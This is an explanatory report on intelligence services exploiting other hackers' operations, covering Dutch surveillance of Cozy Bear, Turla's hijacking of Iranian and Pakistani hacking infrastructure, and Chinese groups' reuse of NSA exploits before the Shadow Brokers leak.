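The camera provided evidence for attribution that no tap could. Another service can copy or take over a group's malware and servers, but it is much harder to fake the faces of ten people arriving at work. The pictures showed who entered the room but not who was typing, and they were useful only because the Dutch already had photographs of Russian intelligence officers to compare them with.

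### Why the warnings didn't prevent the damage

Before the Americans expelled Cozy Bear from the State Department, the hackers emailed someone at the White House from an address that looked like a State Department one. The recipient clicked a link and typed his login details into the page that opened. The hackers used them to reach servers holding emails that President Obama had sent and received, though not the servers that handled messages from his personal BlackBerry. They also got correspondence with embassies and notes on policy and legislation. The Dutch alerted the Americans to this intrusion as well, but by the time they could see the hackers inside the White House network, the hackers already had a password.

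In the summer of 2015 the Dutch saw Cozy Bear attack the Democratic National Committee. The National Memo's *Dutch Spies Caught Russian Hackers Invading Obama White House and Democratic Party* cites a Nieuwsuur report that the Dutch were the first to alert the Americans. This warning seems to have achieved much less than the one about the State Department.

One likely reason is that the DNC was not part of the government. At the State Department, the NSA and FBI could work on the network themselves. A warning about the DNC had to pass from Zoetermeer through American agencies to a private organisation, whose staff then had to believe it and act on it. The National Memo raises the question of why the party didn't respond more strongly.

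American officials also misjudged what the intrusion meant. States often spy on foreign political parties, and a hacker who copies emails to read them looks much the same as one who plans to publish them. De Volkskrant says it took the Americans months to understand the warning. "We'd never expected that the Russians would do this," said Chris Painter, who had been responsible for American cyber policy.

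The Dutch were also watching a different service from the one that leaked the Democrats' documents. Two Russian agencies broke into the DNC separately. As Lawfare explains, the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, hacked the Democrats and then published selected documents to embarrass them. Cozy Bear belonged to the SVR, so even a perfect view of its network might not have revealed what the GRU was planning. The newspaper writes that the AIVD's hackers saw Russia interfere in the election before their very eyes, which blurs the distinction between the GRU's leaks and the theft they saw an SVR group commit against a political party. Still, if the DNC had secured its network properly in 2015, it might have kept the GRU out too.

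### What the Dutch may have kept

Modderkolk's report describes how the Dutch watched Cozy Bear's hacking and warned others about it. The Dutch count as a collector because they obtained intelligence from inside a foreign service's hacking operation, but the report doesn't establish that they copied what Cozy Bear had stolen.

Later reporting suggests that a Dutch service did take files from the Russians. Savage, Goldman and Benner (2023) write in *How Barr's Quest to Find Flaws in the Russia Inquiry Unraveled* that a Dutch spy agency had infiltrated its Russian counterpart's servers and gave the CIA a trove of memos in which Russian analysts discussed what American hacking victims had supposedly said to each other. emptywheel's *How John Durham and Chuck Grassley Covered Up Getting Ass-Handed by Russia* examines a declassified annex to the report by John Durham, the prosecutor the Trump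 administration appointed to review the FBI's Russia investigation. It covers the same material. According to emptywheel, the trove also contained emails that the SVR had stolen from think tanks, the State Department and the president's office. The post describes the service that took the trove as "understood to be the Dutch".

If the Dutch took the memos from Cozy Bear's network, this was fourth-party collection in the full sense, though an unusual case because they gave some of the stolen material back to the country it came from. But nobody has shown that the memos came from that network. The CIA had one of them by 28 July 2016, about two years after the Dutch got into the university building. That timing fits the longer estimates of how long the Dutch had access, but the SVR's analysts may well have worked somewhere else.

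The Americans found the returned material awkward to use. Another declassified document, an appendix to a 2018 report by the Justice Department's inspector general, concerns eight thumb drives from a source it calls "T1", according to Empower Oversight. Senator Chuck Grassley said the drives held data stolen from the State Department and other agencies, along with Obama's emails, NDTV reports. This sounds a lot like what Cozy Bear took, though the government hasn't officially named the source as Dutch. According to the Washington Examiner's *FBI ignored key evidence in Clinton email investigation, DOJ watchdog reveals*, the FBI never fully searched the drives because it worried about the victims' privileged information on them. In a letter published by the House Intelligence Committee (2025), Grassley and the committee's chairman asked the FBI to review the drives, which had been in an FBI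 office in Northern Virginia since 2018.

The memos might not have been true. According to some of them, Hillary Clinton had approved a plan to tie Donald Trump to the Russian hacking. Tricia Anderson, an FBI lawyer, had explained why similar memos from the trove might be inaccurate. The Americans whose words the Russians had stolen might have been exaggerating to reassure donors, the Russian analysts might have added their own opinions, and translators might have made mistakes. Some American analysts suspected that Russia had planted disinformation in the trove. Durham's best assessment was that the emails behind the Clinton claim were composites of several emails stolen from think tanks, and one contained the exact words of a different person's message.

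An intelligence service that copies a stolen email may be able to read what the victim wrote. If it copies the thief's report about that email, it also gets the thief's errors, and perhaps claims invented to please a superior in Moscow.

### The cost of American disclosures

The Americans sent cake and flowers to Zoetermeer to thank the Dutch for the warnings. In 2016 the heads of the AIVD and MIVD discussed the access in person with the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, and the head of the NSA. The Dutch received knowledge, technology and intelligence in exchange. One American source told de Volkskrant that in late 2015 the NSA had broken into the phones of several senior Russian intelligence officers. Another thought it "highly likely" that the Dutch got to see the results.

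American officials then began talking to the press. In March 2017 The New York Times named the Dutch as a source of intelligence on contacts between Trump's associates and Russians, according to DutchNews' *Dutch passed on information about Trump's aides and Russia* (2017). The Washington Post's article on the State Department fight followed in April. The Independent recounts that press reports had revealed that an ally watched the hackers at work and had camera footage of them before anyone publicly identified that ally as the Netherlands. De Volkskrant says that one motive for the leaks was to prove Russian interference while Trump refused to acknowledge it.

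The leaks angered people in the Dutch services, some of whom felt betrayed. The services' two heads complained, but didn't feel that the Americans understood them. NL Times reports a concern that the Post's article might have compromised the Dutch team.

The leaks probably didn't end the operation, because even by the longest estimate the access ended around the start of 2017. But the SVR learned from them that somebody had accessed its camera. It could work out which of its officers had been recorded and look for the same weakness in its other buildings. Modderkolk's sources, some of them Dutch, revealed more than the Post's had, including the country and the location.

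In September 2020 John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, declassified part of the Russian memos hours before a presidential debate and against the advice of CIA and NSA officials. Dutch intelligence had provided the material in the strictest confidence and was reportedly furious. A further disclosure came in July 2025 with the release of Durham's annex. The Dutch could decide whether to share their material, but after that they had little control over what American politicians did with it.

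### Doubts about the story

The AIVD declined to respond to the newspaper's findings. The interior minister, Kajsa Ollongren, wouldn't discuss them with reporters either, according to AP.

A 2018 opinion piece in The Moscow Times noted that in November 2017 the Justice Department was reportedly still in the early stages of a case against more than six Russian officials over the DNC hack. The author found this hard to understand if the Dutch evidence had existed since 2015, and wanted the government to release it. But prosecutors may have been reluctant to expose an ally's camera in court, and their suspects may have been GRU officers whom the Dutch had never seen. The author was right, however, that the public has no photographs or logs to check.

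The State Department intrusion is beyond serious doubt because Ledgett and an NSA spokesperson discussed it openly. The evidence that an ally had access to the hackers' computers and camera is fairly strong. American officials described this access to the Post nine months before the Dutch report, although the two newspapers may have shared sources. Savage and colleagues add some support for identifying the ally as the Dutch. It is harder to know how much the Dutch help mattered, since Dutch officials had reason to be proud of it and American officials had reason to praise evidence against Russia.

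At least one of the newspaper's larger claims, that the Dutch access gave the FBI grounds to investigate Russia's influence on the election, needs qualifying. According to Savage and colleagues, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI opened its investigation of the Trump campaign based on a tip from an Australian diplomat. The newspaper may have meant a separate inquiry into the hacking, but it doesn't make the distinction.

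### Sharing less with Washington

Modderkolk wrote in 2018 that the leaks had made the Dutch services much more cautious about sharing intelligence, and that Trump's election had added to their suspicion. But in April 2025, DutchNews' *Security services still sharing data with US despite concerns* (2025) reported that the services had not scaled back their cooperation with the Americans.

By October that had changed. Erik Akerboom and Peter Reesink, then heads of the AIVD and MIVD, told de Volkskrant that they were sharing less with the United States and working more closely with European services, according to DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025). They linked this to what they saw as Trump's increasingly autocratic course. They also said it was the first time developments in the United States had directly shaped the relationship, which doesn't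 fit well with the caution Modderkolk reported seven years earlier. In 2026 Reesink told journalists that the relationship was still strong but that Europe had to stand on its own feet, as Deutsch reported for Reuters.

A service that doubts an ally's discretion can pass on a warning without revealing its source, but this works best when the warning is vague. In November 2014 the Americans needed the location of each new server while the hackers were still using it, and anyone who received such details for 24 hours could guess that the Dutch were inside Cozy Bear's network.

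## Turla's takeovers of Iranian, Pakistani and criminal hacking infrastructure

A few years after the Dutch broke into Cozy Bear's network, another Russian group, Turla, began doing much the same to hackers in Iran, and later to hackers in Pakistan. Turla was one of the six groups whose tools Kaspersky found on the "Magnet of Threats". Microsoft, which calls the group Secret Blizzard, estimated in December 2024 that Turla had used the tools or infrastructure of at least six other groups in the previous seven years.

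Turla's takeovers left better forensic evidence than any other case of fourth-party collection. Two governments and several security companies examined victims' computers or the traffic between servers, and published file names and internet addresses that other researchers can check. The Korean case depends on a forum post, and the Dutch case mostly on anonymous officials.

It is also fairly well established who is behind Turla. In 2019 Britain and the United States said only that the group was suspected to be based in Russia. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, later attributed Turla to the FSB's Centre 16, which intercepts and decrypts communications and breaks into foreign computers. France and the European Union formally did the same on 13 July 2026. According to European Pravda's *EU exposes multi-year Russian cyber campaign* (2026), the EU says that Centre 16 oversees several groups,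 including Turla. CERT-FR's *Targeting and Compromise of French Entities Using the Turla Intrusion Set* (2026) dates the group's activity back to at least 2004.

The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) names Unit 61240 as the part of Centre 16 that targets France. It lists break-ins at the French embassy in Moscow in 2018 and at a defence research institute in February 2025. The statement describes Turla's direct spying on France, which helps to establish who the collector is, but it does not cover Turla's thefts from other hackers.

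### Iranian tools and servers

In November 2017 and January 2018 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, warned about two implants, Neuron and Nautilus, which Turla was using alongside its own implant, Snake. In October 2019 the NCSC and the NSA published a joint advisory, *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims*, which concluded that both implants were "very likely Iranian in origin". The Iranian hackers behind the implants almost certainly didn't know that Turla had them.

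Turla first tested the Iranian implants on computers it already controlled through Snake, then used them on new victims. It also connected to implants that the Iranians themselves had apparently installed. Those implants accepted only instructions encrypted with the right key, so Turla must have had the keys, and it probably had the Iranians' control software too.

Turla then looked for more of the Iranians' victims. The Iranian hackers had left web shells on some victims' web servers. A web shell is a small hidden program that lets anyone with the key run commands on the server. Turla used computers it had already hacked to scan for these shells at addresses in at least 35 countries. Investigators recovered a scan log from one of these computers. It covered more than 3,500 addresses and marked likely shells "!!!MAY BE SHELL!!! (100%)". When Turla found a shell in a network it cared about,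 it seems to have entered through the shell and then installed other tools.

These figures count places where Turla looked, not victims, but RFE/RL reported attacks on organisations in more than 35 countries. The NCSC's own press statement, *UK and US intelligence exposes Turla group attack*, referred to attacks on "dozens of countries", with most of the victims in the Middle East.

Turla also got into Poison Frog control panels, which an Iranian group that researchers call APT34, OilRig or Crambus used to send instructions to computers it had infected. Turla connected to the panels from its own servers and ordered the victims' computers to download more tools. This was a simple form of victim stealing, because the computers were already set up to take instructions from the panels.

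Turla's most valuable break-in was probably the one into the Iranian operators' own computers. It installed implants there and copied files, directory listings, and keylogger records of the operators' activity. It obtained a list of their active victims, passwords for their servers, and the code needed to build its own versions of Neuron. Those versions didn't depend on any Iranian server, so Turla could keep using the malware even if the Iranians removed Turla from their systems.

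All of this may not have come from one group. CISA's *NSA and NCSC Release Joint Advisory on Turla Group Activity* (2019) names APT34, but cites the security company Symantec for that identification. The advisory itself sometimes refers to Iranian groups in the plural.

### How investigators told the two services apart

The simplest evidence was the order of events. In some cases, an implant was installed from an IP address that researchers associated with Iranian hackers, and later accessed from one associated with Turla. In others, Turla installed Neuron itself, and only Turla's addresses ever connected to it.

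Symantec's *Waterbug*, published in June 2019, reconstructs one case in the Middle East. APT34 had been in the victim's network since at least November 2017. The first sign of Turla was one of its tools, which appeared on a computer there on 11 January 2018. The next day the same computer downloaded a version of Mimikatz, a program that steals passwords from memory, from an APT34 server. Turla's tools appeared on two more computers that day, apparently without using APT34's servers. Only one of the two showed signs of an earlier APT34 infection.

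Although this copy of Mimikatz came from APT34's server, Symantec thought it was Turla's. Somebody had removed almost everything except the password-stealing function. Turla often modified public tools this heavily, but APT34 wasn't known for it. The copy was also wrapped in a custom packer, which disguises a program's contents, and Symantec had seen this packer only in Turla's malware. Symantec knew of one other attack that used the same copy, on an educational target in Britain in 2017, and a known Turla tool had installed it in that attack.

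The packer was weaker evidence than it seemed. Symantec had also found it on a program that installed Neuron, which Symantec took for Turla's own malware, and so believed that only Turla used the packer. Four months later the British and American agencies traced Neuron to Iran. Turla may well have packed its own copies, but the packer could also have come from the Iranians. Symantec's main conclusion still holds, because the agencies independently found Turla connecting to Poison Frog panels from its own servers.

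Russian and Iranian services are unlikely to have been working together. Symantec found no sign of it, and a partner who had given Turla the keys would presumably also have told it where the web shells were. Turla had to scan for them, which suggests that it had stolen a good deal of information about the tools but not a complete list of where the Iranians had put them. Turla also wouldn't normally need to install implants on a partner's computers to find out what the partner was doing.

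The agencies that exposed Turla had run similar operations themselves. Reuters' *Hacking the hackers* (2019), which covered the advisory, also mentioned the Snowden documents, and GCHQ declined to comment on Western operations.

### Inside a Pakistani operation

Black Lotus Labs discovered Turla's largest known takeover while investigating another group's attack on a power generation company. The lab is the research team of Lumen, an American company that runs part of the internet's backbone. *Sheep Dipped* (Adamitis, 2025) describes how the victim's server led the team to a whole network belonging to Pakistani hackers, and how watching that network led them to Turla.

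The Pakistani group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0156, overlaps in activity with groups that other researchers call SideCopy and Transparent Tribe. It spies mainly on government bodies in Afghanistan and India. Lumen's Black Lotus Labs noticed that 11 of Storm-0156's command-and-control servers were communicating with the same three machines, rented from a hosting provider the group hadn't used in earlier campaigns. Microsoft confirmed that the three machines were Turla's. The two companies' reports therefore aren't fully independent, although Lumen saw mostly traffic between servers, while Microsoft could also see what was running on infected computers.

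Black Lotus Labs counts 33 servers and dates the first access to December 2022. The address lists in its report have 33 entries, but two addresses appear twice, so there may be only 31 separate servers. Microsoft saw the takeovers begin in November 2022. They were still going on when Black Lotus Labs last recorded contact, in late November 2024.

Neither company knows how Turla first got in. Once there, it had access to the databases kept by the Pakistani group's server software, which held each infected computer's address, location, operating system and antivirus program, along with uploaded files. Turla installed a backdoor on these servers, and later a tool that recorded everything copied to the clipboard. Microsoft doesn't explain why Turla wanted the clipboard data, but people often copy and paste passwords.

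Some of the data passing through the network would have been hard to get any other way. In early 2023 Storm-0156 was running a server for Hak5 devices, small pieces of hardware that someone has to plug into a computer or network cable, or bring close to a wireless network. Large amounts of data were flowing between this server and a few organisations, including an Indian foreign ministry office in Europe and an Indian defence body. The Pakistani hackers managed the server from two other machines, both of which are on Black Lotus Labs's list of machines in contact with Turla. Turla may therefore have been able to benefit from break-ins that required a Pakistani agent on the spot, though nobody has shown that it did.

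Turla then moved from the servers to the Pakistani operators' own computers. The best evidence is from 4 May 2023. A Pakistani internet address was logged in to one of Storm-0156's servers from 6:19 to 10:48 a.m. GMT. From 5:57 to 8:13 a.m., the same address was also connected to a Turla server that controlled infected machines elsewhere. So for almost two hours, somebody was apparently running a Pakistani spying operation on a computer that was communicating with a Russian group's server. The report's summary dates the move to April, but the detailed evidence begins in May.

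Black Lotus Labs writes that Turla "potentially" gained a lot of data from these computers, including knowledge of the group's tools, passwords for its servers and its victims' networks, and files from earlier operations. The caution is justified because someone watching traffic can see that two machines are exchanging data, but not what the data is. The team does say that Turla took two implants from the workstations, CrimsonRAT and one that Microsoft calls Wainscot. Microsoft adds that Turla put its tools on the staging servers where Storm-0156 kept stolen files.

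Hackers' own computers may be especially easy to steal from. Black Lotus Labs argues that hackers can't safely use modern security software, because it may expose their tools, as Kaspersky's software exposed the NSA's in 2014. Hackers also routinely delete their logs to frustrate investigators, which makes it harder for the hackers themselves to notice an intruder.

### Afghan and Indian victims

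Turla treated Storm-0156's victims in the two countries very differently. In Afghanistan, it used the Pakistani implants to install its own on computers at the foreign ministry, the General Directorate of Intelligence and Afghan consulates abroad. Black Lotus Labs saw three Afghan IP addresses contact Turla's servers for only about a week, which suggests Turla looked around and lost interest. Three other networks stayed in contact for months and sent large amounts of data.

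Against Indian targets, Turla mostly stayed on the Pakistani hackers' servers, some of which held files stolen from Indian military and defence institutions. Microsoft saw only one case in which Turla used a Pakistani implant to install its own on an Indian computer. Black Lotus Labs saw none, but Microsoft may have had a better view of that computer. Turla was selective here too, communicating in 2024 with only seven of the CrimsonRAT servers, although several more were available. Black Lotus Labs believed these seven had the most important Indian targets.

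Microsoft suggests that the difference may be due to the Russian leadership's political reasons, different parts of the FSB covering the two countries, or activity in India that Microsoft missed. The political explanation is plausible because Russia has long sold weapons to India and would be embarrassed if the Indian military found a Russian implant on its computers. If the Pakistani group had already taken the files Turla wanted, Turla could copy them from a Pakistani server with much less risk of such a discovery.

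Black Lotus Labs also suggests that Turla may have sent requests to Indian computers through the implants Storm-0156 had already installed. Copying files already on the server would have given Turla only what the Pakistani hackers had chosen to steal. Through the implants, Turla could have requested other files without installing its own software on the Indian computers, so an Indian investigator would have found only Pakistani malware.

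### Infections left by criminals

Turla has also taken advantage of ordinary criminals, who often infect many computers but have little interest in what is on them. In September 2022, the security company Mandiant found a case in Ukraine involving Andromeda, malware that was common in the early 2010s and, in this version, spread through infected USB sticks. The criminals had let some of their command-and-control domains expire. Infected computers were still trying to connect to those domains, so anyone who registered them could receive the connections and reply.

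Somebody re-registered at least three of these domain names. According to SecurityWeek, one registration took place in January 2022, the month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Several infected computers connected to the domains. The new owner studied them and sent Turla's tools to only one. The first tool surveyed that computer on 6 September, and a backdoor followed on 8 September.

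Mandiant called this a "suspected" Turla operation. MITRE ATT&CK's *C0026* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking methods, likewise describes several of the tools and tactics only as consistent with earlier Turla operations. The only people robbed were the owners of the infected computers, since the criminals had already given up the domain names.

A second case is less clear. In another report, published in December 2024, Microsoft said that Turla had reached devices associated with the Ukrainian military that March and April through Amadey, a botnet that criminals mostly used to install programs that mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Turla sent a survey program to devices that looked promising, such as those connecting through Starlink, the satellite service that Ukrainian front-line units commonly use. It then installed its own backdoors on the devices worth keeping.

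Turla may have broken into Amadey's control panels, or it may have paid to use the botnet, which criminals rent out as a service. The program Turla sent to victims contained the address of a separate Turla server. Microsoft thinks this could mean that Turla didn't directly control Amadey's servers, which is at least as consistent with renting the botnet as with breaking into it. If Turla paid, it bought access from the criminals rather than stealing it.

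Even if Turla did steal access from criminals, that would be only a variant of fourth-party collection, because no foreign service had collected the intelligence. The criminals supplied a way in but hadn't chosen their victims for what they knew, so Turla had to sort through many infected machines to find the few it wanted. Storm-0156, by contrast, had already picked out Afghan ministries.

### Sharing between Russian groups

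In January 2024 Turla's tools also appeared on a Ukrainian military device that already had a backdoor from Storm-1837, a Russia-based group that spies on Ukrainian drone operators. Microsoft didn't see the backdoor download the tools, but thinks it did because they appeared so soon after it. Microsoft was still investigating how Turla had gained control of the backdoor. Storm-1837 may have given Turla access, since both groups worked from Russia against Ukraine, but Microsoft's evidence doesn't establish whether it did.

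The evidence for cooperation is stronger with Gamaredon, another group that targets Ukraine. In 2025 the Slovak security company ESET reported that both groups' malware had been on the same Ukrainian victims' computers. Channel Post MEA's *Gamaredon–Turla Alliance Targets High-Profile Ukrainian Entities in Coordinated Campaign* quotes the ESET researcher Rusnák, who believes "with high confidence" that the groups are cooperating and that Gamaredon provides Turla's initial access. Ukraine's security service thinks officers of Centre 18, part of the FSB's counterintelligence service, run Gamaredon from Crimea, which would mean that one part of the FSB was helping another.

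On the victim's computer, sharing can look the same as theft, because in both cases one group's malware arrives through another's. Investigators therefore have to look at how the second group behaved and how the two are connected. In the Iranian case, Turla searched for its supposed partner's backdoors and installed implants on the operators' machines. It also installed implants on the Pakistani operators' machines, and no known alliance would explain that. Cooperation between Turla and Gamaredon is much easier to believe, because they belong to the same agency and were targeting the same country in wartime. ESET only inferred that they cooperated, though. Parts of one agency can compete, and Turla could conceivably have taken over some of Gamaredon's infections without asking.

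Microsoft counted at least six groups, and its two reports name exactly six: the Iranian hackers, the Pakistani group Storm-0156, the users of Andromeda and Amadey, Storm-1837, and Tomiris, a Kazakhstan-based group whose backdoor Turla tried to use in 2022. Only in the Iranian and Pakistani cases is there published evidence that Turla broke into another state's operation and took its data. A week before Microsoft's second report, Black Lotus Labs called the Pakistani case the fourth on record.

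| First group | What Turla did | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian hackers, by 2017 | Copied files and passwords, gave orders to victims' computers, reused implants | Active acquisition, victim stealing or sharing, repurposing |
| Storm-0156 (Pakistan), from late 2022 | Took over servers and workstations, reached Afghan victims, reused implants | Active acquisition, victim stealing or sharing, repurposing |
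| Tomiris (Kazakhstan), 2022 | Tried to install its own backdoor through theirs | Attempted victim stealing or sharing |
| Andromeda criminals, 2022 | Registered names they had abandoned and picked one victim | Victim stealing |
| Amadey criminals, 2024 | Reached Ukrainian military devices through their botnet | Victim stealing, unless it paid |
| Storm-1837 (Russia), 2024 | Probably used the group's backdoor on one device | Victim sharing, by theft or agreement |
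| Gamaredon (Russia), 2025 | Apparently received access to Ukrainian victims | None, if the groups cooperated |

Passive acquisition is missing from the table, but it would have left these investigators no traces, and Centre 16's job includes interception.

Symantec also found that Turla had combined four NSA tools, including the exploit EternalBlue, in a single program. The tools had already leaked, so Turla could get them without hacking anyone.

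### Saving effort or hiding behind someone else

Microsoft mostly explains the takeovers as an easy way into networks that Turla wanted to reach. Black Lotus Labs puts more emphasis on shifting blame. If the victim finds the intrusion, the evidence points to Iran or Pakistan. A collector that copies files from another group's server also doesn't have to expose its own tools to the files' original owner.

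Symantec considered both motives in the Middle Eastern case. APT34's control panel was known to be easy to break into, so Turla may have used it because it was there. But Turla's first tool appeared on the victim's computer the day before the Mimikatz arrived from APT34's server. Symantec couldn't see how that first tool got there, so Turla may not have needed APT34's access to get in. If Turla had planned to frame Iran, it was strangely careless, because it used its own servers and recognisable tools elsewhere in the same network. Symantec also thought Turla might have come across the Iranian intrusion while preparing its attack and used it on the spur of the moment to confuse investigators.

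Other details suggest that Turla was interested in disguise. It put Neuron, an Iranian implant, on computers it already controlled through Snake, so it gained no new access. Turla may only have been testing the tool or wanted a backup way in, but an implant that looked Iranian could also have misled anyone who found it. In the Pakistani operation, Turla loaded its malware through the same legitimate Windows program that Storm-0156 used and gave its files similar names. Microsoft thinks this may have been an attempt to pass as the Pakistani group.

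Mandiant suspected that Turla chose old malware in Ukraine because defenders with many alerts to check were more likely to overlook it, Security Solutions Media reports. This disguise could work without pointing to another country. Turla also downloaded the same tools several times in a row, which Mandiant took as a possible sign of haste, weak security or automation, according to CyberScoop.

Turla probably wanted both to save effort and to hide, and which motive mattered more seems to have varied. Saving effort best explains Afghanistan and Ukraine, where Turla used other hackers' infections to install its own malware, which investigators could then recognise. Hiding mattered more in India, where Turla almost entirely avoided installing its own malware. The evidence on Iran is mixed. The Record notes that researchers have offered both explanations, and they don't exclude each other, since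 using another group's access provides some cover with no extra effort.

The cover wasn't very reliable. The NCSC connected Neuron and Nautilus with Turla almost two years before it discovered their Iranian origin, which might otherwise have led investigators to blame Iran for Turla's work. In the Pakistani case, investigators discovered Turla because they were already watching the group it relied on. Microsoft lists this among the drawbacks of the method, and adds that another service's victims may not be the ones Turla most wants. After the discovery, Lumen blocked traffic across its network to the known servers of both groups.

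## NSA exploits in Chinese hands before the public leak

Turla could get EternalBlue without hacking anyone because the Shadow Brokers had published it in April 2017. By then two Chinese groups had NSA exploits, one since at least March 2016 and the other since 2015 or earlier. They may have got them without entering the NSA's network, because someone who observes an agency using a tool can copy it.

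### How use gives a tool away

Hackers usually break into a computer over a network by sending it a series of messages that its software mishandles. Anyone recording the target's traffic gets a copy. The recording doesn't include the program that composed the messages, so a group that wants to reuse the exploit has to work out its logic and write its own version. If the hacker delivers an implant over the same connection, the recording may also contain the implant, which the group wouldn't have to rewrite.

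Other exploits give full control of a computer, but only to a hacker who already has limited access to it. The hacker has to run the exploit on the target's computer, where someone monitoring that computer may be able to copy it.

In both cases the owner keeps its tool and may never learn that someone else has it too. The NSA's Territorial Dispute scripts looked for rivals' malware on the computer an operator had entered, so they would have missed equipment recording traffic elsewhere on the network. An agency can lower the risk by using its best exploits rarely, but then it gets less intelligence from them.

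### Buckeye

In May 2019 Symantec's *Buckeye* reported that a Chinese group had used variants of NSA tools about a year before the leak. The group, known as Buckeye, APT3 or Gothic Panda, had been spying since at least 2009, mainly on organisations in the United States. EuRepoC's *APT3/Boyusec* (2023) links it to Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou that acted as a front for China's Ministry of State Security. American prosecutors indicted three alleged members in November 2017.

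On 31 March 2016 Buckeye used a program that Symantec calls Bemstour against a target in Hong Kong, and an hour later against an educational institution in Belgium. Bemstour broke into Windows computers and installed a variant of DoublePulsar, an NSA backdoor. A better version followed in September 2016. In 2017, after the leak, Bemstour also appeared in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam. Symantec thinks the attacks were probably meant to steal information.

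The dates rule out the public leak as Buckeye's source, but whoever stole the Shadow Brokers' files, which seem to date from 2013, could still have passed some of them to China earlier. But Buckeye's DoublePulsar seemed to support newer versions of Windows than the leaked one. Buckeye also never used FuzzBunch, the leaked program for managing DoublePulsar and related tools, which suggests it had only a few pieces of the collection.

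Bemstour relied on two flaws in Windows. The NSA's EternalRomance and EternalSynergy exploits used one of them, and the other was a zero-day that Buckeye had apparently found for itself. Lechtik and Grossman (2019), of the security company Check Point, pointed out in *UPSynergy* that EternalRomance didn't work well on newer versions of Windows, and that the NSA had solved this problem in EternalSynergy with a flaw it already knew about. They reasoned that if Buckeye had possessed the NSA's own program, it wouldn't have needed to find another zero-day to do the same job.

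They found more direct signs of copying in the messages that Bemstour sent. Some contained fixed values where a program would normally use new ones for each connection. Bemstour also held fragments that it never used, including what looked like the name of somebody's computer. A developer working from a recording might well have copied such details without knowing which ones mattered.

Lechtik and Grossman concluded that Buckeye had rebuilt EternalRomance from captured traffic. They think the traffic most likely came from a Chinese machine that Buckeye was monitoring while the NSA attacked it, perhaps as the NSA's hackers moved between computers in the victim's network. They acknowledge they can't prove this beyond doubt. Their company, Check Point, started from Symantec's discovery, and Symantec had also considered captured traffic more likely than the alternatives.

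Symantec thought DoublePulsar's original developers might have added the extra layer of disguise around Buckeye's copy, but Lechtik and Grossman attribute it to Buckeye, which perhaps didn't want to reveal that it was using an American implant. If Buckeye also added the support for newer versions of Windows, there is less reason to think its DoublePulsar came from somewhere other than the Shadow Brokers' files. That would not affect the argument from the zero-day and the odd messages.

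Rebuilding the exploit took considerable skill. Lechtik and Grossman think Chinese developers were studying the same part of Windows at roughly the same time as the NSA, and the Chinese version needed fewer steps than the original. But capturing the traffic gave the developers a working example for a fraction of its development cost. Symantec said in a press statement, reproduced in Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, that this was the first time it had seen a group recover unknown exploits used against that group and attack others with them. The NSA had also repurposed a captured zero-day, but security companies had no malware from that case to examine.

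Buckeye seemed to disappear in mid-2017, but someone kept using Bemstour with different malware until at least September 2018. Buckeye may have replaced its other tools after its exposure or given Bemstour to an associated group.

### Jian

The other case involved an exploit that was thought to be Chinese. Microsoft patched the Windows flaw it used in March 2017 and attributed the exploit to APT31, a Chinese group that Microsoft called Zirconium. Itkin and Cohen (2021), in *The Story of Jian*, named the exploit Jian and looked for other work by its developers. They searched for malware containing a distinctive table of settings from Jian and found two files from the Shadow Brokers' leak. One was EpMe, an NSA exploit for the same flaw.

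EpMe, like Jian, works only from inside a computer. It belonged to DanderSpritz, a toolkit that NSA hackers used after breaking in.

Jian and EpMe shared details that had no effect on whether the exploit worked, such as a window named "h", a print job numbered 5, and a meaningless pair of characters used as the name of both a printer driver and a document. They also arranged the data in memory in the same way. Two services can discover the same flaw independently, but these similarities mean that one developer almost certainly copied the other, unless both copied somebody else. Itkin and Cohen found no sign of a common source.

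The NSA also reused other services' tools, so the similarities alone don't show who copied whom, but Jian's mistakes show that its developers copied the NSA. Jian contained code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. This code made sense in the NSA's toolkit because EpMe shared a component with another exploit, EpMo, that did work on Windows 2000. Jian's developers had also started to renumber the Windows updates that the program recognised, but stopped halfway and left zero with two contradictory meanings, as if they were afraid of breaking something. A message they had added for testing mentions an "overflow", a different kind of flaw from the one they were exploiting. The window name is also evidence of copying, because every NSA exploit Itkin and Cohen examined, going back to 2008, used "h" when it needed a window name.

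| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Date of the NSA files that contain EpMe |
| 27 October 2014 | Date recorded in the core of Jian |
| 6 May 2015 | Date recorded in the finished tool |
| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers first appear |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft patches the flaw |
| 27 March 2017 | Microsoft attributes the exploit to APT31 |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EpMe |
| 22 February 2021 | Check Point identifies Jian as a copy |

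Developers can fake the dates recorded in a program, but a folder name left in Jian also includes "2015". Even if both dates were false, Microsoft had a sample of Jian before the Shadow Brokers published EpMe. Schneier (2021), in *Chinese Hackers Stole an NSA Windows Exploit in 2014*, accepts Check Point's timeline and thinks the Shadow Brokers were probably Russian.

Microsoft learned of the flaw from the incident response team at Lockheed Martin, an American defence company. Itkin and Cohen take this as a hint that APT31 had attacked an American target, in which case a Chinese group had used the NSA's own exploit against the United States. For almost four years, public accounts attributed the exploit to APT31, although the NSA had written it.

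### What the evidence favours

The researchers considered several ways in which the tools could have reached China:

| Route | Buckeye's tools | APT31's copy of EpMe |
|---|---|---|
| Capture during an NSA attack on a Chinese system | Most likely, in Check Point's view | Possible |
| Capture on a third party's system that both sides were in | Possible but less likely | Possible |
| Theft from an NSA server | Possible, with less technical support | Possible |
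| A leak by an insider | Possible, with less technical support | Not among Check Point's suggestions |

All but the last would count as fourth-party collection. In the case Check Point considers most likely for Buckeye, though, the collector would be on the intended victim's side. The third-party route would need a shared computer like the "Magnet of Threats".

Itkin and Cohen don't say which route led to Jian. They are confident that APT31 had the EpMe files themselves, in both 32-bit and 64-bit versions, so a recording of the exploit's effects wouldn't have been enough. An NSA operator would presumably send a computer only the version it could run, so APT31 either caught the NSA attacking both kinds of computer or found the two versions together, and an NSA server is an obvious place to find them. However, someone who got into a server holding the whole toolkit would probably have taken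 the other exploits too, and Itkin and Cohen found no indication that APT31 had EpMo. This slightly favours capture during an attack, but APT31 may have kept EpMo in reserve.

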